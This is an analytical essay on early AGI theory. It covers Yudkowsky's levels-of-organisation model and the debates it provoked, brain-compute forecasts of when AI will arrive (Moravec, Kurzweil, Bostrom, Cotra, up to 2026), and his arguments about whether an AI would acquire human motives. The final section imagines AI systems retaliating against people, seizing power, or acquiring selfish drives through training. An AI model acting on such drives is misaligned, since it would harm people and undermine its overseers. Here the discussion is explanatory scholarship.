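- It has to change a mental image. Someone who imagines a red lemon doesn't see a flat red patch, because the lemon keeps its shape, shading and texture.
- The mind has to be able to learn it from experience without an impractical amount of computing.

Psychologists had good evidence that human concepts are more than labels with definitions. One word primes related words, and people consider some members of a category better examples than others. But neither finding shows what a kernel looks like.

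His most detailed example was the concept "five". An AI could remember one group of five objects and pair its members one to one with those of a new group. If nothing is left over on either side, the new group also has five. He preferred this slow procedure to a built-in counter because the AI could break it into parts and change them. For example, relaxing the rule about leftovers turns "five" into "at least five" or "at most five".

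He proposed teaching such concepts through small puzzles in a simulated world of billiard balls. The AI would have to choose correctly ten times in a row. With two options each time, it would do this by luck only once in 1,024 attempts. Even then it might learn the wrong concept. If it took a fixed time to process each ball, it could pass by learning "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Psychologists had similarly thought that babies in an experiment were responding to the number of objects, but the babies turned out to be responding to the length of the objects' outlines.

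At the next level, a thought combines concepts to build or alter a mental image, much as a sentence combines words. Yudkowsky supposed that some processes generate possible thoughts and others check whether they are worth pursuing. He had evidence that people use their visual machinery for imagery. Brain scans showed activity in the primary visual cortex when people imagined things, and one experiment found that imagined patterns could produce coloured afterimages, though weaker ones than real patterns do. The anatomy of cats also fitted this idea, since about 10 million nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that supplies it, and only about 1 million run forwards. Yudkowsky suggested that the backward fibres help to draw mental images.

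Deliberation is the level at which a mind uses its thoughts. He ranked a mind's models of the world by their use, from matching the facts, to predicting what will happen, to choosing among given actions, to inventing a new series of actions that leads to a goal. He cited far fewer experiments for this level than for vision, and relied more on introspection and evolutionary argument. The evidence is therefore weakest for the process that he thought contributed most to intelligence.

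### Imagining a triangular light bulb

To show the levels working together, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with rounded edges, and reconstructed how he got there:

1. His mind selected shape as the part of "triangular" that mattered, and ignored the colour of the triangle and the thickness of its lines. He wasn't aware of this step. He guessed that past uses of the word had already marked shape as the important feature.
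2. His mind applied the triangle to the bulb and met a conflict, because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. He noticed the conflict but not how his mind had detected it.
3. A pyramid replaced the triangle. He guessed that his mind had tried several concepts related to "triangle" at once and kept the best fit, though he couldn't rule out a single direct route.
4. His visual system drew the pyramid, starting with its general features and working down to the details.
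5. A second conflict appeared. A pyramid has sharp edges, and sharp glass cuts people. The concept "light bulb" had evidently brought with it the knowledge that bulbs are glass.
6. His mind smoothed the edges, and the image became stable.

He estimated that the whole process took him less than a second. He stressed that he was using introspection to introduce his ideas and not as evidence for them. This was wise, because he observed only the two conflicts and the final picture, and guessed most of the rest.

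The example does make a good case against one older technique, the semantic net, which stores knowledge as labelled nodes joined by links. Yudkowsky argued that if someone replaced all the labels with random names, nobody could work out which node had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". A node labelled "light bulb" has no shape for a triangle to alter, so a program using a semantic net would have nothing to work with at step 2. But the example doesn't show that a machine has to follow these six steps. A program with a good geometrical model of a bulb might reach the same pyramid in a quite different way.

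### Two hundred steps a second

Yudkowsky took the limiting speed of a neuron to be about 200 firings a second. If each step in a mental process has to wait for the one before, the number of steps is limited too:

steps in sequence ≤ 200 per second × time in seconds

Picturing the light bulb took less than a second, so it needed fewer than 200 steps in sequence, however many neurons were active at each step. Yudkowsky inferred that this left people too little time to reason that sharp glass is dangerous, and that their reaction must come from the same quick perceptual system that notices real broken glass.

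He also inferred that the brain does so much in parallel because it has no other way to do anything interesting in 200 steps. He thought it conceivable, though he had no particular evidence, that when something reminds a person of a past event, the brain compares the current image with every stored memory at once.

A computer has the opposite strengths. In 2002 a processor ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the neural rate, but no affordable machine could match 100 trillion synapses working simultaneously. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that designers ask what a mental process would look like if it had evolved on computer hardware. For example, a program might use "fuzzy hashing" to store similar memories in the same place and search only there, instead of checking every memory. Such an AI might miss associations that are obvious to people, but might compensate with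 longer chains of reasoning.

The 200-step limit is useful for testing theories of the brain because it rules out any account of a quick thought that needs thousands of successive operations. But it doesn't show which of the many possible parallel processes the brain uses. In AI design, the limit served mainly as a reason not to copy the brain.

### "A useful inspiration but a dangerous template"

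That was how Yudkowsky described evolution, and he departed from the human model in several places.

| Feature | In people | In the proposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the levels | From neurons up to deliberation | The same, with code in place of neurons |
| Source of concepts | Sensory experience | The same |
| Senses | Sight, hearing, touch and others | At first, senses for simulated billiards, a 100 × 100 Go board, or code |
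| Inner voice | Turns thoughts into sentences | Optional, if something else does its work |
| Development | General intelligence came last, on top of complex older parts | A primitive but complete mind comes first |
| Goals | Many separate drives left by evolution | The AI values an action for the results it predicts |

The last part of Yudkowsky's paper concerns seed AI, a first, primitive AI designed to improve its own design. He thought such a mind might have advantages over people, such as being able to inspect and change its own workings, add new hardware, and perceive code directly. He compared a human programmer, who cannot perceive code this way, to a blind painter. He described humans as "a noncentral special case" among possible minds, and considered it very unlikely that an AI would reach the human level and stay there, because he saw nothing to suggest that human intelligence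 is a natural limit.

Yet he kept the basic organisation. He advised anyone who simplified the human design to do it with "a healthy dose of anxiety", in case they removed something important. For example, a designer might leave out the brain's machinery for recognising faces as a human peculiarity, but some evidence from people with brain damage suggested that it also helps people become expert at other fine visual distinctions.

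Yudkowsky saw the weakness in the simplest argument for copying people. AI researchers had failed to build minds without senses, but he pointed out that they had also failed to build minds that couldn't walk on two legs. He therefore proposed a specific role for the senses, which was to supply the material for concepts and a workspace for thoughts. This is a much better argument than Hales's appeal to the only proven example, because someone could test it by building a mind that gets its concepts another way. Still, the proposal came from studying people. Yudkowsky wrote that a theory of minds in general wasn't ready, because researchers had only one kind of mind to study and even two would be too few to reveal a pattern.

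### Houston's corrections

The first detailed criticism came within a day. On 8 April 2002, Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience at Carleton University in Ottawa, sent SL4 a list of comments on the draft.

He thought that the median for the brain was probably 200 firings a second, and said that some neurons he had studied could reach about 1,000. That makes the limit five times higher for processes that use the fastest neurons. This barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because 1,000 steps a second is still far fewer than a computer's 2 billion.

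Houston also disputed Yudkowsky's estimate that a signal could in theory cross the brain in roughly one step. He put the figure at five or more, because signals pass through several neurons on the way. If so, two distant regions can exchange far fewer than 200 messages a second, which tightens the time limit on any thought that depends on both. Houston added that a neuron's internal chemistry may carry as much information as its firing. He said these chemical changes take seconds or minutes, which is too slow to add many steps to a quick thought, but they could alter what each neuron does with its signals.

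Houston's point about feedback connections was more awkward for Yudkowsky's theory, which needed the fibres running back from the visual cortex, or something like them, to produce mental images. Yudkowsky had written that these fibres had no standard explanation. Houston replied that many papers presented evidence that they help to control contrast. The fibres could do both, and Yudkowsky had acknowledged that neuroscientists allowed for his interpretation but did not assert it. But if the fibres already have another function, their existence is weaker evidence for his theory. A later copy of the paper still gives the figure of 200 and describes the connections as having no standard explanation.

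Houston also commented on the higher levels. He asked why the section on thought didn't mention working memory, the short-term store used in thinking. Psychologists' standard account divided it into a store for inner speech and another for images, and he thought Yudkowsky had described both "perfectly" without naming them. He also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the overall flow of human thought is serial, because he thought it was parallel at every level, with a few bottlenecks such as speech. A builder who mistakes the limits of speech for the limits of thought might give an AI a bottleneck it doesn't need. Yudkowsky did allow that an advanced AI might have several thoughts at once.

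### What counts as perception?

Goertzel, who was editing the book, had trouble with the theory's vocabulary. He used "perception" to mean the processing of signals from the outside world. In a message of 13 April, Yudkowsky explained that he used the word much more broadly, to include imagined objects, abstract properties and a mind's awareness of its own activity.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this using a mathematical example. Goertzel made up the concept of functions on the interval from −5 to 5 whose third derivative stays between 0 and 1, and said he hadn't learned it from any image. Yudkowsky answered that inventing the concept had created abstract imagery, from which Goertzel's mind then learned it. He added that it wasn't much of a concept until it had a name, and proposed "dodomorphic fizzbin".

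Goertzel replied that he had nameless concepts all the time. He accepted that imagery was important for some abstract thought, but believed people sometimes move from one abstraction to another without it. He wrote that visual thinking works well for calculus and relatively poorly for abstract algebra, where the symmetries are unlike those of three-dimensional space. He also thought that creative minds make new concepts by opening up old ones and mixing their contents. Yudkowsky doubted that human minds do this. Goertzel thought the levels without such mixing were "fine for dogs and bunnies" but left out what makes human thought special.

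On 4 May, Yudkowsky blamed much of the confusion on a cultural divide between computer scientists and brain scientists. He said that computer scientists treat perception and thought as separate systems, while brain scientists don't. He also defined imagery more exactly, as the contents of working memory in the senses and in a few systems that work across them, such as the sense of number.

His earlier message had described some evidence for such a system. Experimenters trained rats to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When the rats got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four, apparently adding the flashes to the sounds. This supports the idea of a number sense separate from both senses, but it falls far short of showing that people do abstract algebra with imagery.

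Goertzel was right to press for a definition. If every abstract idea counts as imagery, then "all thought uses imagery" is true by definition and can't guide a designer. In his reply in May, Yudkowsky partly fixed this by claiming that abstract imagery interacts with the rest of the mind much as sensory imagery does. Psychologists could test that claim by looking for cases where abstract imagery behaves differently.

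They also disagreed about what their own minds were like. Yudkowsky had said that people think one thought at a time, such as "I need to get this paper done" or "I sure want some ice cream right now". Goertzel said that in his mind such thoughts seemed to occur simultaneously, and that only hard neurological proof would persuade him otherwise. Yudkowsky replied with a narrower and more plausible claim, that several wishes may be active together but a person can silently pronounce only one sentence at a time. Goertzel suspected that both men were observing accurately but incompletely, and that their thought processes might differ. If their thought processes did differ, introspection was a poor guide to the shared human machinery that Yudkowsky wanted to describe.

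### A theory without a program

A working AI could have settled some of these questions, but neither man had one. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he was "doing everything wrong" with Novamente, whose concepts, in Yudkowsky's view, had no internal structure. Yudkowsky had not implemented or tested his own theory. He called it "a descriptive rather than a constructive account", meaning that he had explained what the parts of a mind do but not how to build them. He intended to try implementing it as soon as the Singularity Institute found the money, but wrote that he couldn't promise it would work.

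The biggest gap was in how to form the kernel that every concept needs. Yudkowsky worked out only one method, which was to notice when examples cluster on a single feature, as when all the winning objects in a game are red. He acknowledged that this method can't detect a relationship between two features. It would give an AI a concept of "red", but the paper contains no method for combining "triangular" with "light bulb".

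## Could the brain's computing power show when AI would arrive?

Nobody in 2002 had a working design for an AGI, so forecasters couldn't predict its arrival by estimating how much work was left. Some instead estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then worked out the year in which a computer would match it. Much of the method's appeal was that it didn't require a theory of intelligence. It later spread to AI safety, where researchers wanted to know how long they had to prepare, and people were still arguing about it in 2026.

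### Two ways to measure a brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 signals a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

This estimate counts every signal that crosses a connection as one operation. None of its three numbers is exact. The total would be five times higher if each neuron had 5,000 connections, and a tenth of the original total if a typical neuron fired only 20 times a second.

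Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took a different approach. He was a roboticist, and he knew how much computing a robot needs to do roughly what the retina does:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
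3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate is 200 times smaller than Kurzweil's because he counted the computation an efficient program would need to get the same result, rather than the signals in the tissue. He allowed only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind programs that would imitate about a thousand neurons as a group.

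The third step is the weakest, because Moravec scaled by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given a factor of 1,000 and an answer a hundred times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled an earlier calculation that used neuron counts and came to 10¹³. Neither choice has much support unless the rest of the brain does about as much computation per neuron or per gram as the retina.

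Moravec checked his estimate against chess. He rated Deep Blue's special chips as equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, the two figures are consistent if Kasparov's brain was a thirtieth as efficient at chess as it was at the things it evolved to do. Moravec thought this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate.

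In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom treated the two approaches as the ends of a range. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end. For the upper end he counted signals, assuming 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

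### From operations to a year

Forecasters then relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every one or two years. If it doubles every D years, then

waiting time = D × log₂(operations needed ÷ operations available)

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which managed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Putting the various brain estimates into the formula gives approximately these years:

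| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling by neurons | 10¹³ | 2000 | 2002 |
| Moravec, scaling by volume | 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2007 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 2018 |
| Bostrom's upper end | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

The largest estimate of the brain's computing power is 25,000 times the smallest, but choosing it delays the predicted date by only 15 to 22 years. An error of a factor of 1,000 amounts to ten doublings of computing power, which take 10 to 15 years, so forecasters could be relaxed about how little they knew of the brain.

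The price of the computer matters about as much. Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use a machine like it. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. $20 million is 20,000 times $1,000, a difference of another 14 doublings. So a forecaster who had answered every question about neurons could still be off by 14 to 21 years if they misjudged how much people would spend on the computer.

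### Where would the software come from?

At best, this calculation gives the year when computers would be fast enough. To get a date for AI, a forecaster also has to assume that the software will be ready by then or soon after.

Moravec had some evidence for this. In his experience, a robot whose computer ran 1 million instructions a second could follow a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text had also improved with hardware, from early ones that used hand-built letter detectors to later ones that learned new typefaces from examples. Bostrom used Moravec's history to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers' computers were about as powerful as an insect's nervous system.

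Slow hardware clearly held some programs back. Researchers knew roughly how to write a program that follows a road, for example, but had to wait for a machine that could run it. But nobody knew even roughly how to write a program with general intelligence.

Bostrom did treat software as a separate problem. He proposed giving a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, and letting it learn from cameras, microphones and people, as a child does. The amount of neuroscience needed would depend on how much of the adult brain's structure is specified by genes, which Bostrom argued was probably not much. As evidence, he cited the ferret experiment that Hawkins later used, and people blind from an early age, who can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He conceded that some evolutionarily older parts of the brain are less flexible. For example, no other region can take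 over from the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. His "wild guess" was that scientists would know enough neuroscience for this approach by about 2012.

Kurzweil (2002) expected brain scanning to supply the software. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, he said that few people still doubted the hardware would be powerful enough, and that a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years was a conservative scenario. His main example was Lloyd Watts's software model of about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. The model performed much like people in hearing tests and could pick out a voice coming from a particular place.

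Kurzweil also made an argument from genetics in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He estimated that the useful part of the genome comes to only 23 million bytes, while a description of the brain's connections would take about a million times more. The genome must therefore contain a fairly short set of instructions for growing a brain that then organises itself. This is a good reason to think the basic design is compact, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to find it soon, because short instructions can be very hard to work out from the brain they produce. Kurzweil also said that the brain has hundreds of regions, each working on its own principles, so fifteen was a small fraction of the total.

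In that reply, he expected brain-level hardware for $1,000 by 2020, the software around 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate the biological kind by perhaps 2040 or 2050. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level machines in 2029 and the "singularity" in 2045. Kurzweil allowed ten years for the software and named the science that was supposed to produce it, so it is unfair to group him with Moravec, as people often do, as someone who thought a fast enough computer would become intelligent on its own.

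The first real test of the method came by October 2005, when Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Someone who trusted the method could conclude that Moravec's estimate was too low or that the software was late, but the calculation could not show which. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom wrote that having the hardware still "leaves the software problem". By March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and explained that in 1998 he had only meant to set out the case for it.

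### The cost of training

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith revisited these estimates in a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety. He judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary. His central figure, 10¹⁵, falls between Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

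His colleague Ajeya Cotra used this kind of estimate differently. A machine with a brain's computing power still has to learn, and in modern AI the learning takes far more computing than the finished program needs for any one task. Developers build a neural network and show it a huge number of examples, adjusting its connections slightly each time. So Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train a network that runs on about as much computing as a brain. Roughly, her answer was:

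training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience. N is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. H is the length of each example in seconds, which depends on the skill being learned. Feedback on a next-word prediction can come within a second, but feedback on whether a plan worked may take days.

Cotra's figures, as Yudkowsky later quoted them, included 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ training updates. If each update uses an example lasting one second, training takes 10²⁹ operations in total, and if each example lasts a day, it takes about 10³⁴. GPT-3, which in 2020 was OpenAI's most advanced language model (a neural network trained to predict text), had taken about 10²³. Cotra's dates were so much later than Moravec's because she largely agreed with the earlier forecasters about how much computing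 a brain does in a second, but multiplied that figure by ten trillion or more to account for training.

Moravec partly foresaw this. In 1998 he expected that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large sets of training data, and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot. But he didn't account for the factory computers in his forecast.

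Cotra was unsure which biological quantity to use, so she took a weighted average of several, which she called anchors. Most were versions of the calculation above with shorter or longer examples. One was the computing done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, nearly all of which were nematode worms. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gave her results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

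She also needed to know how much less efficient an artificial network is than a brain. She compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and concluded that artificial networks were about 300 times worse. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422* in 2026, objected that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, her estimate contained hardly any information about machine learning in 2020, which it was supposed to describe.

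### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky had already mocked the original calculation in a 2008 essay, "Failure By Analogy". His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) extended the criticism to Cotra in an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. He included himself among those who were wrong, since in 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off.

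His main argument is easier to follow with symbols. Call the computing power available at time t C(t), and people's knowledge of how to build AI K(t). Let R(K) be the computing power that builders with that knowledge would need. AGI becomes possible when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters had drawn careful graphs of C, but they had no graph of K and almost no idea of R. Yudkowsky argued that the brain shows how much computing evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's, which is little help in estimating how much people will need at any particular level of knowledge. He was confident that a skilled builder could manage with less computing than a brain uses, partly because a computer can do far more steps in sequence.

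Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a brain runs on. Nobody would make that prediction, because brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he thought the same was true of computation.

The joke is good, but the two cases are less alike than he suggested. By 2021 researchers had strong evidence that neural networks improve in a fairly regular way when developers train them with more computing power. Nobody had found a similar pattern for electricity, apart from the computing it powers, so computation was at least the right sort of thing to measure. Still, the comparison shows that a forecaster needs a reason to apply the brain's figure to a machine, and Moravec had offered very little justification.

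Yudkowsky also cited the writer Charles Platt's law that people always forecast AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 median and the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 headline date were both about thirty years away, and Kurzweil's date for the software was close to that. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 was a little shorter. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't show which forecasts are wrong, because a forecast made thirty years before AI arrives would fit the law and be correct. More recent forecasts also no longer fit the pattern. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, 18 years ahead, and some forecasters now expect the decisive steps within about a year.

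A less famous passage in the dialogue, which proved more important, challenged Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given task every two or three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at Go in 2016. He found it unbelievable that programmers with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used, as the assumption implied.

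Cotra's defenders answered that he had misread her report's purpose. She had described one expensive route to AI and calculated when someone could afford it. If researchers found a cheaper route first, AI would come sooner, so her dates were closer to a loose upper limit than to a prediction. This fairly describes part of her reasoning, but she also treated her median as a reasonable central estimate, after allowing for delays the calculation left out.

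Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and he suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that if developers enlarged GPT-3's design to the size of a brain and trained it with the methods of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4. Their developers also added new training methods, so this isn't a clean test of his guess, but it doesn't support the idea that large language models were about to stop improving. He did concede to his imaginary opponents that he couldn't argue both that Cotra's calculation carried almost no information and that its date was predictably too late. He ended up saying that the method was uninformative, and that he separately believed AI would come sooner.

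### Checking the forecasts in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asked why the date in Cotra's report now looked about twenty years too late. He used a review by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had predicted well how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They had expected better algorithms to make each operation about 30% more effective every year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

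Taking everything together, they expected the effective computing power behind the best AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander put the distance that AI had to cover at about twelve factors of ten. At a steady rate of growth,

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

This comes to about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual one. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the resulting date was 2030.

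Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved roughly every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research suggested that it would instead understate it, because algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part. Yudkowsky had tested the same part against Go.

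Comparisons with the brain had surprisingly little effect on Cotra's dates. Alexander found that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result. Nobody can yet check whether the brain comparison was right. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations, six years of growth at the actual rate leads to roughly 10²⁹ by 2026, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms. Cotra's formula gives the same figure for a brain-sized network trained on one-second examples. If AGI arrives soon, this match would be only weak evidence for the brain comparison, because her anchors covered so many factors of ten that one of them was likely to end up near the answer.

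Alexander also gave Yudkowsky a mixed score. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate, but he had also expected a new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Alexander judged that this hadn't happened, although around 2024 developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Others consider that the kind of change Yudkowsky meant.

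The newest forecasts don't use the brain to estimate when AI will arrive. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. It relied heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also extended trends in how much work AI does at AI companies. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), still estimated how much effective computing power a given ability requires, as Cotra had, but based this on the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

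These are much better things to measure because they come from the machines being forecast, but forecasting is still hard. Less than three months before the November update, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred had a chance of under 4%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show that the resulting AI would surpass experts in every other field.

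If the November forecast is even roughly right, the older dates will look better than Cotra's. Kurzweil expected the software around 2030, and Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. But AI did not advance by the routes they described. Language models did not come from brain scans, and their developers train them with backpropagation, which Bostrom had described as biologically unrealistic and unlikely to work well in large networks. Cotra's forecast probably put the date too late, but it was mostly right about how AI would improve.

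Moravec's guess of the 2020s was also good, but the machines of that decade are not the ones he described. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 32 years on a computer with his brain-equivalent 10¹⁴ operations a second. Companies did it much faster by using the sort of expensive hardware he thought nobody would waste on imitating a person. He noted in the same paper that a machine has to be trained only once and can then be copied as often as its owner likes, but he overlooked how important this was.

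## Why did the same writers warn against expecting human motives?

Forecasters who compared computers with brains were estimating what a machine would be able to do. They had no comparable method for working out what it would want, and it was easy to fill the gap with human feelings. People supposed that an AI might resent its makers or seize power, because a person in its position might. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document from the Singularity Institute, called such thinking "the curse of futurists" and spent a chapter attacking it. The argument goes like this:

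1. Selfishness, revenge and rebellion come from evolved adaptations, which took natural selection a very long time to build.
2. Machinery that complicated doesn't appear in a computer program by accident, any more than pizzas grow on palm trees.
3. An AI will therefore lack these drives unless somebody builds them in.
4. It may still do something that looks selfish or vengeful, but only when this serves another of its goals.

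Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He did not think designers had to produce this behaviour by copying the human instinct for friendship.

### Punching an AI in the nose

If someone punches a person in the nose, the person's adrenaline rises and their hands form fists before they have thought about it. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching an AI instead, and traced how it might respond as it learned more about people:

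1. An infant AI notices that something bad has happened and looks for a cause it can change. The easiest one is its own position, so it decides not to stand there next time.
2. A slightly older AI works out that the attacker aimed the punch, so the next one would follow it if it moved. It can try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision, or discover the motive behind the decision and deal with that.
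3. The AI doesn't know the motive. Since people often do things for reasons it can't see, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should be punching itself every so often.
4. A programmer explains that the punch served no good purpose. The AI then asks the attacker to stop valuing the outcome in which someone has punched an AI.

At no stage does the AI think of hitting back. Doing so would injure a human being, which in itself gets the AI nothing it wants. Yudkowsky compared it to reacting to a fire alarm by changing your shirt. To invent retaliation from scratch, an AI would have to understand several things that people take for granted:

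- The attacker meant to cause damage.
- The attacker has a particular idea of what "the AI" is. Suppose an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 GB of memory, and someone who hates it pulls out 1 GB. The AI can tell that this will make it worse at managing traffic. It has no obvious reason to conclude that the person is attacking it, rather than its memory or the city's traffic.
- Two parties can be opponents, so that each wants whatever frustrates the other. An AI might learn this from chess, but it would still have to see that a person and an AI can be related in the same way.
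- Hitting back can prevent later punches, because people are less likely to hit someone who retaliates. This works only on attackers who consider the consequences.

Even an AI that understood all this might decide against hitting back, because onlookers who would forgive a person for doing so might demand that the machine be destroyed.

Yudkowsky himself noted a large exception. A real AI would probably have read internet archives and found thousands or even millions of hints that people punch back. In a footnote, he added that a fairly stupid AI could take this response from human literature without understanding the reason for it. The same AI might instead go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that the attacker had stopped loving it.

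The footnote describes how a machine could acquire human behaviour without evolving it or having a programmer install it on purpose. Yudkowsky treated this as peculiar to immature systems, because he expected programmers to give an AI its goals and the AI to reason from them. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so what he treated as an exception is now usual.

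### Would an AI give itself the instinct?

In Yudkowsky's experience, people who accepted this argument often replied that if retaliation is sometimes useful, an AI that can rewrite itself will install a reflex for it, because a reflex is faster than reasoning.

He replied that this is a good reason for people to have reflexes but a poor one for computers. Neurons are so slow that many extra steps before acting would delay a person too much. A processor that runs 2 billion steps a second can work out afresh each time whether hitting back would help, and he guessed that skipping this check would make the AI's response only between 0.01% and 1% faster. But the AI would then sometimes hit people when doing so damaged its other goals. An AI that judged the change by its present goals would almost certainly reject it.

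This works for the kind of AI he had in mind, which has explicit goals and checks each change to itself against them. It works less well for a system that developers train by rewarding good results, because training can strengthen a habit simply because it led to reward, without anyone checking the habit against the goal it was supposed to serve.

### Goals without a self at the centre

Yudkowsky gave more weight to selfishness than to retaliation, and called the absence of selfish goals perhaps the most fundamental difference between a human and a Friendly AI. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced creatures whose goals centre on themselves, but he thought a mind could have goals without being self-centred. He compared an AI to a being whose map of the world leaves out its own body. If you pointed at this being and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what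 was behind it.

He described self-centred goals as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". If he was right, an unselfish AI would have no selfish temptations to overcome. This mattered for safety because he thought it would be hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved once it could modify itself or had become cleverer than its owners, so he wanted designers to avoid making one.

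He explained self-serving beliefs in a similar way. In his example, four equally able people want to lead a tribe. One admits to wanting the perks, and one makes a modest and accurate case. Another lies about being the best candidate, but the tribe is good at detecting lies. The last sincerely overestimates his own ability, so he can make grand promises without lying, and he wins the most support. Over many generations, this favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without such a history would be as likely to favour a random tadpole as itself, though he conceded that some malfunctions might more often affect the AI's view of its own workings.

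Some of his critics answered that designers might have to evolve an AI, which would then have human instincts anyway. He replied that they would first have to reproduce the conditions that shaped those instincts. For self-serving beliefs, these include competition, politics and something like a face that gives away what its owner believes. This is a good answer to the claim that all evolution leads to human nature, but it also implies that designers who make AIs compete for allies and influence would be recreating some of those conditions.

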